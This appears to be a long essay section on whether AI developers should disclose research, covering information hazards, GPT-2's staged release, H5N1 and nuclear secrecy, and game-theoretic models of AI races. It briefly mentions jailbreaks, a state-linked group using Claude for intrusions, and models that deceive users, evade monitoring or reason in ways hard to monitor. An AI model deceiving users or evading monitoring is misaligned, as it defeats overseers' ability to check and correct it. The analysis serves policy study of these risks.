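Publication most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not discover it, a group that Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone." A new scientific insight is most useful to strong teams that had nearly discovered it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and weights help anyone who could not afford to train the model.

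Defenders may also have already known what was published. If they did not, publication can alert them to the problem or give them an idea for a solution. An alert is valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. A company can change the code of its own website in an afternoon, but changing the habits of millions of people is much harder. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to give up.

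Publishing research on attacks does not guarantee that researchers will work on defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) counted 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers at security conferences and journals. The counts at AI venues were much closer, at 332 and 297. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined papers on AI agents built for hacking and found that 57% acknowledged possible misuse but only 15% reported countermeasures.

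Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned that AI misuse tends to exploit social life, which can't be patched the way software can. This reasoning applies less well to AI systems that break into computers, since they target software.

### Software flaws, bird flu and nuclear weapons

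In computer security, the usual practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the company that maintains the software, and they agree on a publication date. The company writes a patch and sends it to users before the finder publishes the details. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a long dispute between supporters of this approach and practitioners who prefer to publish immediately because public embarrassment forces companies to act. Both sides want the flaw to become public eventually. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, many computers install it automatically, and attackers are quite likely to find the same flaw themselves.

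Publishing security flaws works less well even for mechanical locks. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building.

Research on dangerous pathogens can be even harder to defend against. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. That December, a US biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials could look for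 the same mutations in wild and farmed birds. But this would give only a warning, and making enough of a new flu vaccine takes months.

The board also wanted the missing details shared privately with scientists and officials who had a good reason to see them. Nobody had a working system for doing this, and participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing in full after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its position, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with the mutations and methods included. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites the dispute to show that scientists may restrict publication when the hazard is severe. But the restriction lasted only a few months, partly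 because nobody had arranged in advance who could see the details.

Governments have been much stricter about nuclear weapons. American law treats information about their design as "born secret", so it is classified from the moment it exists unless officials release it. Shevlane and Dafoe explain the logic with uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help anyone build a better bunker. Basic facts such as the size of an explosion help people plan a defence and reveal far less about how to make a bomb. For nuclear power, by contrast, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, universities and campaign groups, notes that the 2011 Fukushima reactor disaster led some people to ask whether nuclear engineering should become more transparent. So it can make sense to conceal weapon designs but publish reactor faults, even within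 one field.

### The staged release of GPT-2

AI researchers had their first large public argument about these questions in 2019. On 14 February, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, though sometimes only after several attempts. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a smaller model with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

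The company said it feared the model could be used to write misleading news articles, impersonate people online, post abusive or fake content on social media, and produce spam or phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss its publication norms.

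OpenAI did not begin with a timetable. It promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review reported that the company moved to what it called a "staged release" in May. The full sequence ran as follows:

| Date in 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | Model with 124 million weights |
| May | Model with 355 million weights; larger versions to selected partners only |
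| August | Model with 774 million weights |
| November | Full model with 1.5 billion weights |

Other groups caught up during those nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion weights. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month. But Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, working with the University of Washington, cooperated by adopting staged releases of their own.

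OpenAI's partners used the time to study possible misuse. In a Cornell University experiment, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible after a person had selected the better samples, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the 774-million-weight version. OpenAI took this small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for several ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. It thought a working system would probably need to catch 99.9% or more, and recognised that publishing the detector would help people evade it.

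By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no cases of anyone using it that way. It admitted that it could not know about every threat.

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, some of whom said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was seeking publicity. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he argued that they were dangerous and that researchers therefore needed access to guard against misuse. He reached the same conclusion from opposite premises, which suggests that some of the opposition came from a general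 commitment to openness.

The two camps still disagree about the GPT-2 decision. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, attributes the decision's "outsized caution" to the company's old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, rejected this account. He said that nobody had based the decision on that belief, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI at the time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He worried that the new version of events would place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to delay a release. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that OpenAI had merely looked silly without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake.

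Jack Clark, who was also involved and later co-founded Anthropic, came to think he may have been right about the risk but wrong about the timing. By the time he wrote this in 2024, anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

The absence of known misuse is weak evidence for either side. GPT-2 may have been harmless, or too unreliable to be useful to spammers, and OpenAI could not observe private use of the released models. The delay can't have prevented much harm if the full model caused little after its release. But the delay had few drawbacks, and part of its purpose was to practise for more dangerous models. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) identified this as one source of the disagreement. People who expected much more dangerous systems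 soon had reason to develop release procedures early, even if GPT-2 did not need them.

### Misuse of stronger models

Some of the misuse that OpenAI feared in 2019 did occur with later models. In May 2024 the company reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its models to write posts and comments. The models made the text cheaper to produce, but none of the campaigns seemed to have gained a much larger audience as a result.

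AI-assisted hacking has become more serious. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. Claude's weights are not public, so withholding weights does not always prevent misuse, but it did allow Anthropic to notice the activity and ban the accounts.

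No developer can do this once people have the weights on their own machines. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that offenders were using freely available image models to produce sexual images of children. Detection tools and new laws have followed the abuse.

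The evidence on biology comes mostly from tests and expert judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The report adds that even well-intentioned work on AI defences can speed up the development of offensive capabilities. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to the danger of publishing today's models.

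### A worked example

Suppose a researcher finds a way to make AI customer-service agents reveal people's account details. Twenty criminals have the skill to exploit it, and 12 of them (60%) would find out about it even if it weren't published. Each would cause $1 million of damage. If the finding stays secret, nobody develops a fix, so the expected damage is $12 million.

Publication informs the other eight criminals, which adds $8 million of potential damage and brings the total to $20 million. But it also has a 90% chance of leading to a working fix, which 80% of companies would install. On average, publication therefore prevents 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the attacks, or $14.4 million of damage. The expected damage is then $5.6 million, which is $6.4 million less than without publication.

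All these numbers are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on each assumption. The table changes one factor at a time and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | Damage if secret | Damage if published | Effect of publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.0m | $5.6m | Saves $6.4m |
| Only 20% of the skilled criminals would find out anyway | $4.0m | $5.6m | Costs $1.6m |
| The paper includes an easy tool, so 50 criminals can use it | $12.0m | $14.0m | Costs $2.0m |
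| The chance of a working fix is 40% | $12.0m | $13.6m | Costs $1.6m |
| Only 40% of companies install the fix | $12.0m | $12.8m | Costs $0.8m |
| Half of the attacks happen before the fix is ready | $12.0m | $12.8m | Costs $0.8m |
| Defenders have a 75% chance of finding the fix unaided | $4.8m | $5.6m | Costs $0.8m |

Publishing helps if the share of attacks that the fix stops is larger than the share of capable attackers who would otherwise have remained ignorant. This rule holds when nobody would find a fix without publication and publication does not give more people the skill to attack. In the original case, the two shares are 72% and 40%.

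The damage per attack does not affect whether publication reduces or increases total damage. If each attack cost $1 billion, publication would save $6.4 billion in the original case and lose $1.6 billion if only 20% of the criminals would have found out anyway. But mistakes become much more expensive, and a researcher can reverse a decision to keep a finding secret but not a decision to publish it. This favours a short delay when the estimates are very uncertain, unless attackers are already using the finding.

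### Four kinds of AI finding

Disclosing general parameters gives criminals no method of attack and defenders no fix, so the expected damage is $12 million whether or not they are disclosed. These facts are more like the size of a nuclear explosion than the design of the bomb, so the case for or against disclosing them has to rest on something other than misuse.

Safety findings often resemble software flaws, but how closely depends on how the developer has released the model. Suppose the finding is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer can install a fix everywhere at once. Even with a 50% chance that the fix works, publishing after it is ready lowers the expected damage from $12 million to $10 million. If people have downloaded the weights and only 10% of copies receive the fix, the fix stops 5% of attacks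 and the expected damage rises to $19 million.

Many safety findings involve no attacker. A report that a model deceives its users, or evades monitoring while doing a task, mainly helps other developers look for the same fault. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that the remedy for unintended harms is often to repair the technology itself, before or after publication. The case for disclosure is strongest for such findings, although a company may want time to repair its own system first.

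Results about dangerous capabilities need to be separated into the conclusion and the method. Suppose tests show that a model can help someone with little training make a pathogen. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could then screen orders more carefully without seeing the test transcripts. Publishing only the conclusion is closer to issuing a public health warning. If it alerts one extra attacker and leads to precautions that stop 10% of attacks, the 13 attackers cause $11.7 million of damage, slightly less than the original $12 million. If the developer also publishes the prompts and the model's answers, which resemble the methods sections of the H5N1 papers, all 20 attackers can use them, and the same precautions leave $18 million of damage.

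A recipe for a frontier model is most like a weapon design, because few people can use it and there may be no adequate defence against what they build. Suppose ten groups have enough chips and money to use the recipe, and each would do $1 million of damage with the resulting model. If the recipe is kept secret, four of them work it out themselves and do $4 million of damage. If it is published, all ten can build the model, and the damage is $9 million if publication helps defenders stop only 10% of the attacks. Publication would reduce the total damage only if it helped them stop more than 60%.

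But the comparison with weapons is incomplete, since the same recipe can produce a model that finds and repairs software flaws. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* acknowledges the argument that broad access speeds up work on countermeasures and that restricting access concentrates power, though it argues that attackers may still have the advantage in biology. Both claims could be right, but a published recipe would let people train models for either attack or defence, and its publisher could not restrict it to one.

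### Telling defenders first

Differential disclosure means giving information first, or only, to people who can use it for defence. The standard example is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which lets a company prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. This addresses the case in the table where half of the attacks happen before the fix is ready. Researchers can also favour defence in what they publish, for example by releasing a tool that protects a system and withholding the one that attacks it.

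After GPT-2, Partnership on AI developed a wider set of options as part of a project on publication norms. A researcher can delay publication until protections are ready, until a fixed date announced in advance so that others can prepare, or until an outside event, such as another group coming close to the same result. The researcher can also release weaker versions first, or can let people apply for access. Controlled access makes criticism and replication possible without putting everything online.

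These norms were voluntary, and the organisation recognised their weaknesses. If one developer waits for safeguards, a competitor can use the delay to launch a similar system without them. A company can also claim to be withholding research responsibly when it is really protecting its intellectual property. A legal duty could reduce both problems by applying the same rules to every developer and requiring a reason for each delay.

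A disclosure mandate would have to settle who receives the information. When someone finds a flaw in Windows, they can notify Microsoft. Partnership on AI points out that nobody has equivalent responsibility for realistic fake video, because the weakness is in human vision. A researcher could tell people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that, and checking each claim takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping. Even asking around for suitable recipients may reveal that the dangerous technology exists.

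The choice also affects who gets to judge the developer. OpenAI chose its four research partners for GPT-2, all of them American institutions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral third party, a "staged release board", decide who receives access, so that researchers would have less reason to fear losing it over unflattering results. The board would need members with enough technical knowledge to choose well, and many such people have ties to the companies. It would also have to decide whether to give access to competing developers, which may be both the best able to fix a shared fault and the most eager to exploit the information commercially.

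A disclosure duty would probably be safest if recipients were chosen before an emergency. A regulator could approve security teams, public health laboratories and independent researchers under published criteria, let rejected applicants appeal, and decide which kinds of finding each group may see. The H5N1 board had to improvise such a system while two finished papers awaited publication. The regulator could also set a deadline, as in software disclosure, so that safety findings would become public on a fixed date unless the developer could show that defenders needed longer. Transcripts and recipes that no patch can make safe would be available only to the approved recipients.

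## Does disclosure make developers race harder?

Disclosure can make a catastrophe more likely even if no one misuses what is published, because it can encourage rival AI companies to race, which means accepting more risk in order to be first. Publishing a recipe can encourage racing by narrowing the gap between developers. Publishing general parameters and test scores changes the gap much less, but it lets developers see how large the gap is. These two effects are easy to confuse, and the best-known model of an AI race covers only the effect of what rivals know.

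### Why a lead matters for safety

Bostrom argued that if developers share their science and source code, they will differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the frontier when somebody is about to build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Suppose a method for controlling such a system takes six months to install and test, and nobody can begin until the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and still finish first, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place, possibly to someone less careful.

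A close race also discourages safeguards that reduce a system's performance. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. As more developers get near the frontier, it becomes more likely that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree not to. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that fragmenting an industry shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

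Openness about safety techniques should ease the race, since a developer that can copy a rival's safeguards does not have to spend time inventing its own. Bostrom supported this openness as long as it did not reveal too much else, which can be hard to ensure. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make models follow people's intentions, but it also helped make chatbots a commercial success. Bostrom also welcomed openness about goals, because developers who expect to benefit from a rival's success have less reason to cut corners. Companies could strengthen this effect by owning shares in one another.

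Bostrom acknowledged that openness about science might do little harm at an early stage, because the information would have spread anyway by the time it mattered. That exception applies less if the critical period is close. In his essay for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo wrote that there was a good chance that someone would train AGI before the end of this decade.

The argument also depends on the leader using its lead to work on safety. A lead gives the leader time to pause without falling behind, but it may prefer to use that time to get further ahead.

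### A model of two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this worry. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

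Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how much it dislikes losing. A team does not care who wins if its enmity is 0, and it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s* and the laggard lets it win, the laggard can expect *s*(1 − *e*). To win instead, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ. Cutting corners is worthwhile for the laggard if

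*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. If it were any safer it would lose, and if it were any less safe it would add danger for no benefit. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's choice is

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*),

which matches the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it loses and also 0.3 if it cuts its own safety enough to win, so it gains nothing by cutting safety. If enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader takes every precaution.

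This model illustrates Bostrom's argument about recipes. If publishing the leader's methods shrinks its lead from 0.3 to 0.1, the chance of disaster rises from 70% to 90% when enmity is 1, and from 40% to 80% when enmity is 0.5.

### Does it help to know who is ahead?

Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of changing the teams' information but not their capabilities. Suppose neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both choose the same safety level, so each has an even chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally safe rival, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, for an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(2*e*), again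 with a maximum of 1.

If µ is 1, safety is therefore 0.5 when enmity is 1, and 1 when enmity is 0.5. The chances of disaster are then 50% and 0%. When both teams know that the lead is 0.3, the chances rise to 70% and 40%. Armstrong and colleagues called this increase "the curse of too much information", and people sometimes cite it as a reason for secrecy.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. Today's frontier developers know a great deal about their own capabilities and less about their rivals', so a disclosure law would start from partial knowledge. The model covers this case too. A team's safety is then its own capability divided by 1 + *e*, so weak teams take the largest risks. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster for two teams, averaged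 over all the capabilities they might have.

| Enmity | Maximum capability (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Disclosure moves the teams from the fourth column to the fifth. That makes no difference in the first row, lowers the risk by 14 percentage points in the second and raises it in the other two, so disclosure can reduce the danger even in the model that gave the curse its name. When capabilities are private, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, and so both teams must be weak. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from teams that are close in capability, whether they are weak or strong. As µ grows and skill starts to matter more than corner-cutting, pairs of weak teams become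 rare faster than close pairs do.

### Adding luck

In Armstrong's model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states and uses "decisiveness" to mean how much a small advantage matters. A state with a 0.3-point lead wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 86% of the time at 6. As decisiveness increases without limit, the model approaches Armstrong's.

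They found that public information is safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In the example they plot, with enmity of 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot and cutting corners gains a state little, so the benefit of knowing about a large gap outweighs the harm of knowing about a small one. Private information is still no safer than states knowing nobody's capabilities, including their own.

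It is hard to say how decisive a small lead is in the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to be less decisive when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and more decisive when a new technology is a variation on an existing one. Frontier models are increasingly variations on a familiar design, which suggests that disclosure is becoming more dangerous. But companies often overtake one another, so small leads have not mattered much so far. This could change if a company used its AI to speed up its own research and a small lead began to widen as a result.

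They illustrate the theory with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 it discovered that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. Secrecy had hidden a weakness that might have reassured the Americans. By contrast, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, it publicly revealed that it was slightly ahead in space. The United States hurried to launch its own satellite four months later. South Africa kept its nuclear programme secret and built six weapons without setting off a regional race.

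These cases are suggestive at best, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to fit the theory. Even so, the missile case doesn't fit it very well. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. The atomic bomb may be a better example of secrecy causing a race. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one.

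A large gap is not always reassuring, even when both sides can see it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work, a larger gap increases the risk when hostility is high.

### Pacing and cheating

The models above describe a single decision about safety, but real companies can watch one another and respond. In September 2026, Amodei called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

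In one model of an AI race between two firms, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower rate. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, a permanent race is unstable, because a firm would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival did not. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm holds back because it knows that if it races, its rival will too.

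This threat is weaker if the firms can't see each other's newest models. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model stays hidden for a fixed period between development and deployment. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival notices. In the intermediate range, restraint is stable only if the hidden period is short enough.

For example, suppose that a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2 and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1. The firm discounts future profits at a rate of 3, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the disaster risk is a constant 0.75 whenever capabilities are ahead of it. Permanent restraint is then worth 0.40 to each firm. Cheating is worth 0.36 if the rival notices at once, but its value climbs towards 0.44 as the hidden period gets longer. It passes 0.40 when the hidden period reaches about 0.27. (The units are arbitrary,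 so this isn't a number of months.)

Here, the firms need to see how capable each other's internal models are. They don't need the recipes, and a system card at launch comes too late. Disclosure makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh show that a full-speed race between both firms remains stable however short the hidden period is, and that prompt disclosure can't produce restraint when the firms think the risk is low. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) also finds that monitoring matters. In its model, when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they can't monitor each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give up first.

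These models reach different conclusions about the effects of information partly because they give firms different ways to use it. In Armstrong's model, a team that learns its rival's capability can only adjust its own level of safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can also detect cheating and respond to it. The remaining disagreement depends mostly on how hostile the competitors are and how much a small lead is worth. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that the earlier models also treat capability as given, while real developers buy it by spending on computing and staff. A company that learns it is behind may therefore buy more chips rather than lower its safety standards.

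Disclosing capabilities can also show rivals that a goal is achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to race for superintelligence, and finds that they have more reason to race when they are confident it can be built. When they are moderately uncertain, pausing is rational in more cases, because neither country is sure that anyone can win. OpenAI's mathematical proofs gave rivals almost no help in building the model that produced them, but the proofs may have persuaded some investors that such a model was worth funding.

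### What people do in a simulated race

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in these situations. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a repeated game. In each round, a player chose "Safe" development, which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe" development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

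The preregistered predictions failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, and their general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead, although this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

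If AI companies behave similarly, disclosure would reassure the company in the lead and alarm the one behind it. But players could see each other's choices in every version of the experiment, so it can't show whether secrecy would have made them play more safely. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone.

Comparing real companies would not settle the question either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing itself is likely to promote secrecy, so if the most secretive companies are also the fastest, competition may have caused both.

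### Kokotajlo's change of mind

Kokotajlo used to think that openness would lead to an intense race, and that the winner would either cut corners on safety or use AGI to seize power. He changed his mind largely because he came to believe the race was happening anyway. He had expected rivals to speed up when they heard that a competitor had passed a milestone, but he now expects them to go about as fast as they can regardless. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what American companies are doing whether or not they tell the public. He notes that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He thinks a serious slowdown would need an international agreement.

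This is a good reply to the claim that announcements make companies try harder. It is a less convincing reply to Bostrom, because a company already working as hard as it can will still go faster if it gets a better method. Kokotajlo's proposal mostly avoids this problem because it does not require companies to disclose recipes, and he thinks safety cases do little to help rivals race.

His point about spying also applies better to governments than to companies. American AI companies are probably worse at spying on one another than the Soviet Union was at spying on the Manhattan Project. A competitor could use even a table of test scores to see which line of research was working and to help raise money. It is uncertain how much this would speed the competitor up, and Kokotajlo does not estimate it.

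By September 2026 there was some reason to doubt that every developer was committed to racing. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead rival AI companies, soon voiced support for Amodei's call to slow down. Public support is easy to voice, and they may not act on it. But if companies would slow down provided others did too, disclosure could reduce racing, a better result than Kokotajlo's argument implies.

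### Would sharing every algorithm remove the prize?

Some supporters of publishing nearly all AI research argue that it would weaken companies' motive to race. A company looks for better algorithms largely because it can keep them from its competitors. If it had to share each algorithm immediately, finding one first would give it no advantage.

Designs that let a model reason at length without written words, for example, could make it more capable but harder to monitor. Each company has a motive to investigate such designs in case a competitor develops one first. If all research were public, every company could see that nobody else was trying, and any company that succeeded would have to share the result with its competitors. Confidential audits would not remove the motive in the same way, because a company could still keep the design for itself if it persuaded the auditors that it was safe.

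Sharing would probably reduce the reward for an improvement without removing it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm still profits when both firms advance together. With the values in the example above, a small improvement of 0.1 raises a firm's profits by 22% if the firm keeps it secret and by 11% if its rival gets it too. If finding the improvement cost 15% of profits, the firm would pay for it under secrecy but not under compulsory sharing.

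Companies also compete on things that a publication rule would not affect. Bostrom compares an inventor that owns a complementary asset to a mining company that invents a new extraction technique and profits from the ore in its own mines, even if everyone else can copy the technique. Computing power is the AI equivalent of the ore. Suppose one developer has 100,000 chips, another has 50,000, and a published idea doubles what each chip can do. The larger developer gains the equivalent of 100,000 extra chips, and the smaller one gains only 50,000. The larger developer therefore still has a reason to look for such ideas, and both have a stronger reason to buy chips. Private data, established products and the time competitors need to copy a method give companies further reasons to keep developing AI.

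Developers would therefore compete less on algorithms and more on chips and data centres. That may be an improvement, since Bostrom thinks governments can control computing power more easily than algorithmic breakthroughs. But it would favour the richest companies, and developers can rush just as much when they compete on computing power.

Losing the incentive to invest can reduce the risk or increase it. Slower progress on capabilities would give safety researchers more time. But companies also fund much safety research from the revenue they expect from new models. And a company that still wanted an exclusive advantage could move its best work abroad or hide it, which would be worse for safety than ordinary commercial secrecy.

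### One company or every company

A company that discloses alone puts itself at a disadvantage, while its competitors get most of the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B each start with a payoff of 2. Disclosing lowers a company's own payoff by 1, because its rival learns something useful about its progress. It raises the rival's payoff by 2, because the rival gets that information, warnings about faults and some assurance that the company isn't secretly rushing ahead. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

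| | B discloses | B keeps its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| **A discloses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A keeps its secrets** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B discloses, A gets 4 by staying secret and 3 by disclosing. If B stays secret, A gets 2 by staying secret and 1 by disclosing. So A does better by staying secret whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2 when they could each have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a law requiring both companies to disclose would solve it.

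The main argument for making disclosure mandatory is that voluntary disclosure penalises the companies most willing to do it, which may well be the more careful ones. A law removes this penalty by applying to their competitors too. A company can therefore sincerely support a disclosure law while keeping its own secrets until the law is passed.

The result holds only if disclosure helps the rival more than it hurts the company that discloses. This is plausible for safety findings and general parameters. But a company that discloses a recipe might lose 3 while its rival still gains only 2. Each company would then get 1 if both disclosed, compared with 2 if both kept their recipes secret. The public might still gain from a law requiring disclosure, because the table includes only the companies' payoffs and leaves out most of the harm from a catastrophe, but the companies would have good reason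 to resist it.

Requiring everyone to publish also wouldn't restore a lead that publication has removed. Suppose two-thirds of the leader's 0.3 lead in Armstrong's model came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing. Once everyone publishes their algorithms, the lead falls to 0.1. For the leader to remain as safe as before, enmity would also have to fall by two-thirds. Bostrom hoped that a commitment to share would build goodwill, since companies that expect to benefit from AI even if they lose the race have less reason to hurry, but it would take a great deal of goodwill to make up for the smaller lead. He also warned that developers who all work from the same code might build systems with the same flaw.

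The information also has to be true. A leader may exaggerate its progress so that others give up, as Khrushchev tried to do, and a company that is cheating on an agreement to slow down has a reason to understate its own. Mutual disclosure without verification could leave each company as suspicious as before.

A national law binds only the developers in that country. If the United States required its developers to publish their recipes and China did not, American companies would be disclosing alone. Countries might avoid this by agreement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. According to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, the leader has a reason to offer this as long as the laggard is not too close behind. Without such a pact, having to publish general parameters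 and safety findings would still give foreign rivals some idea of how far ahead American companies are, but having to publish recipes would also help those rivals catch up.

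## How much secrecy keeps from rivals

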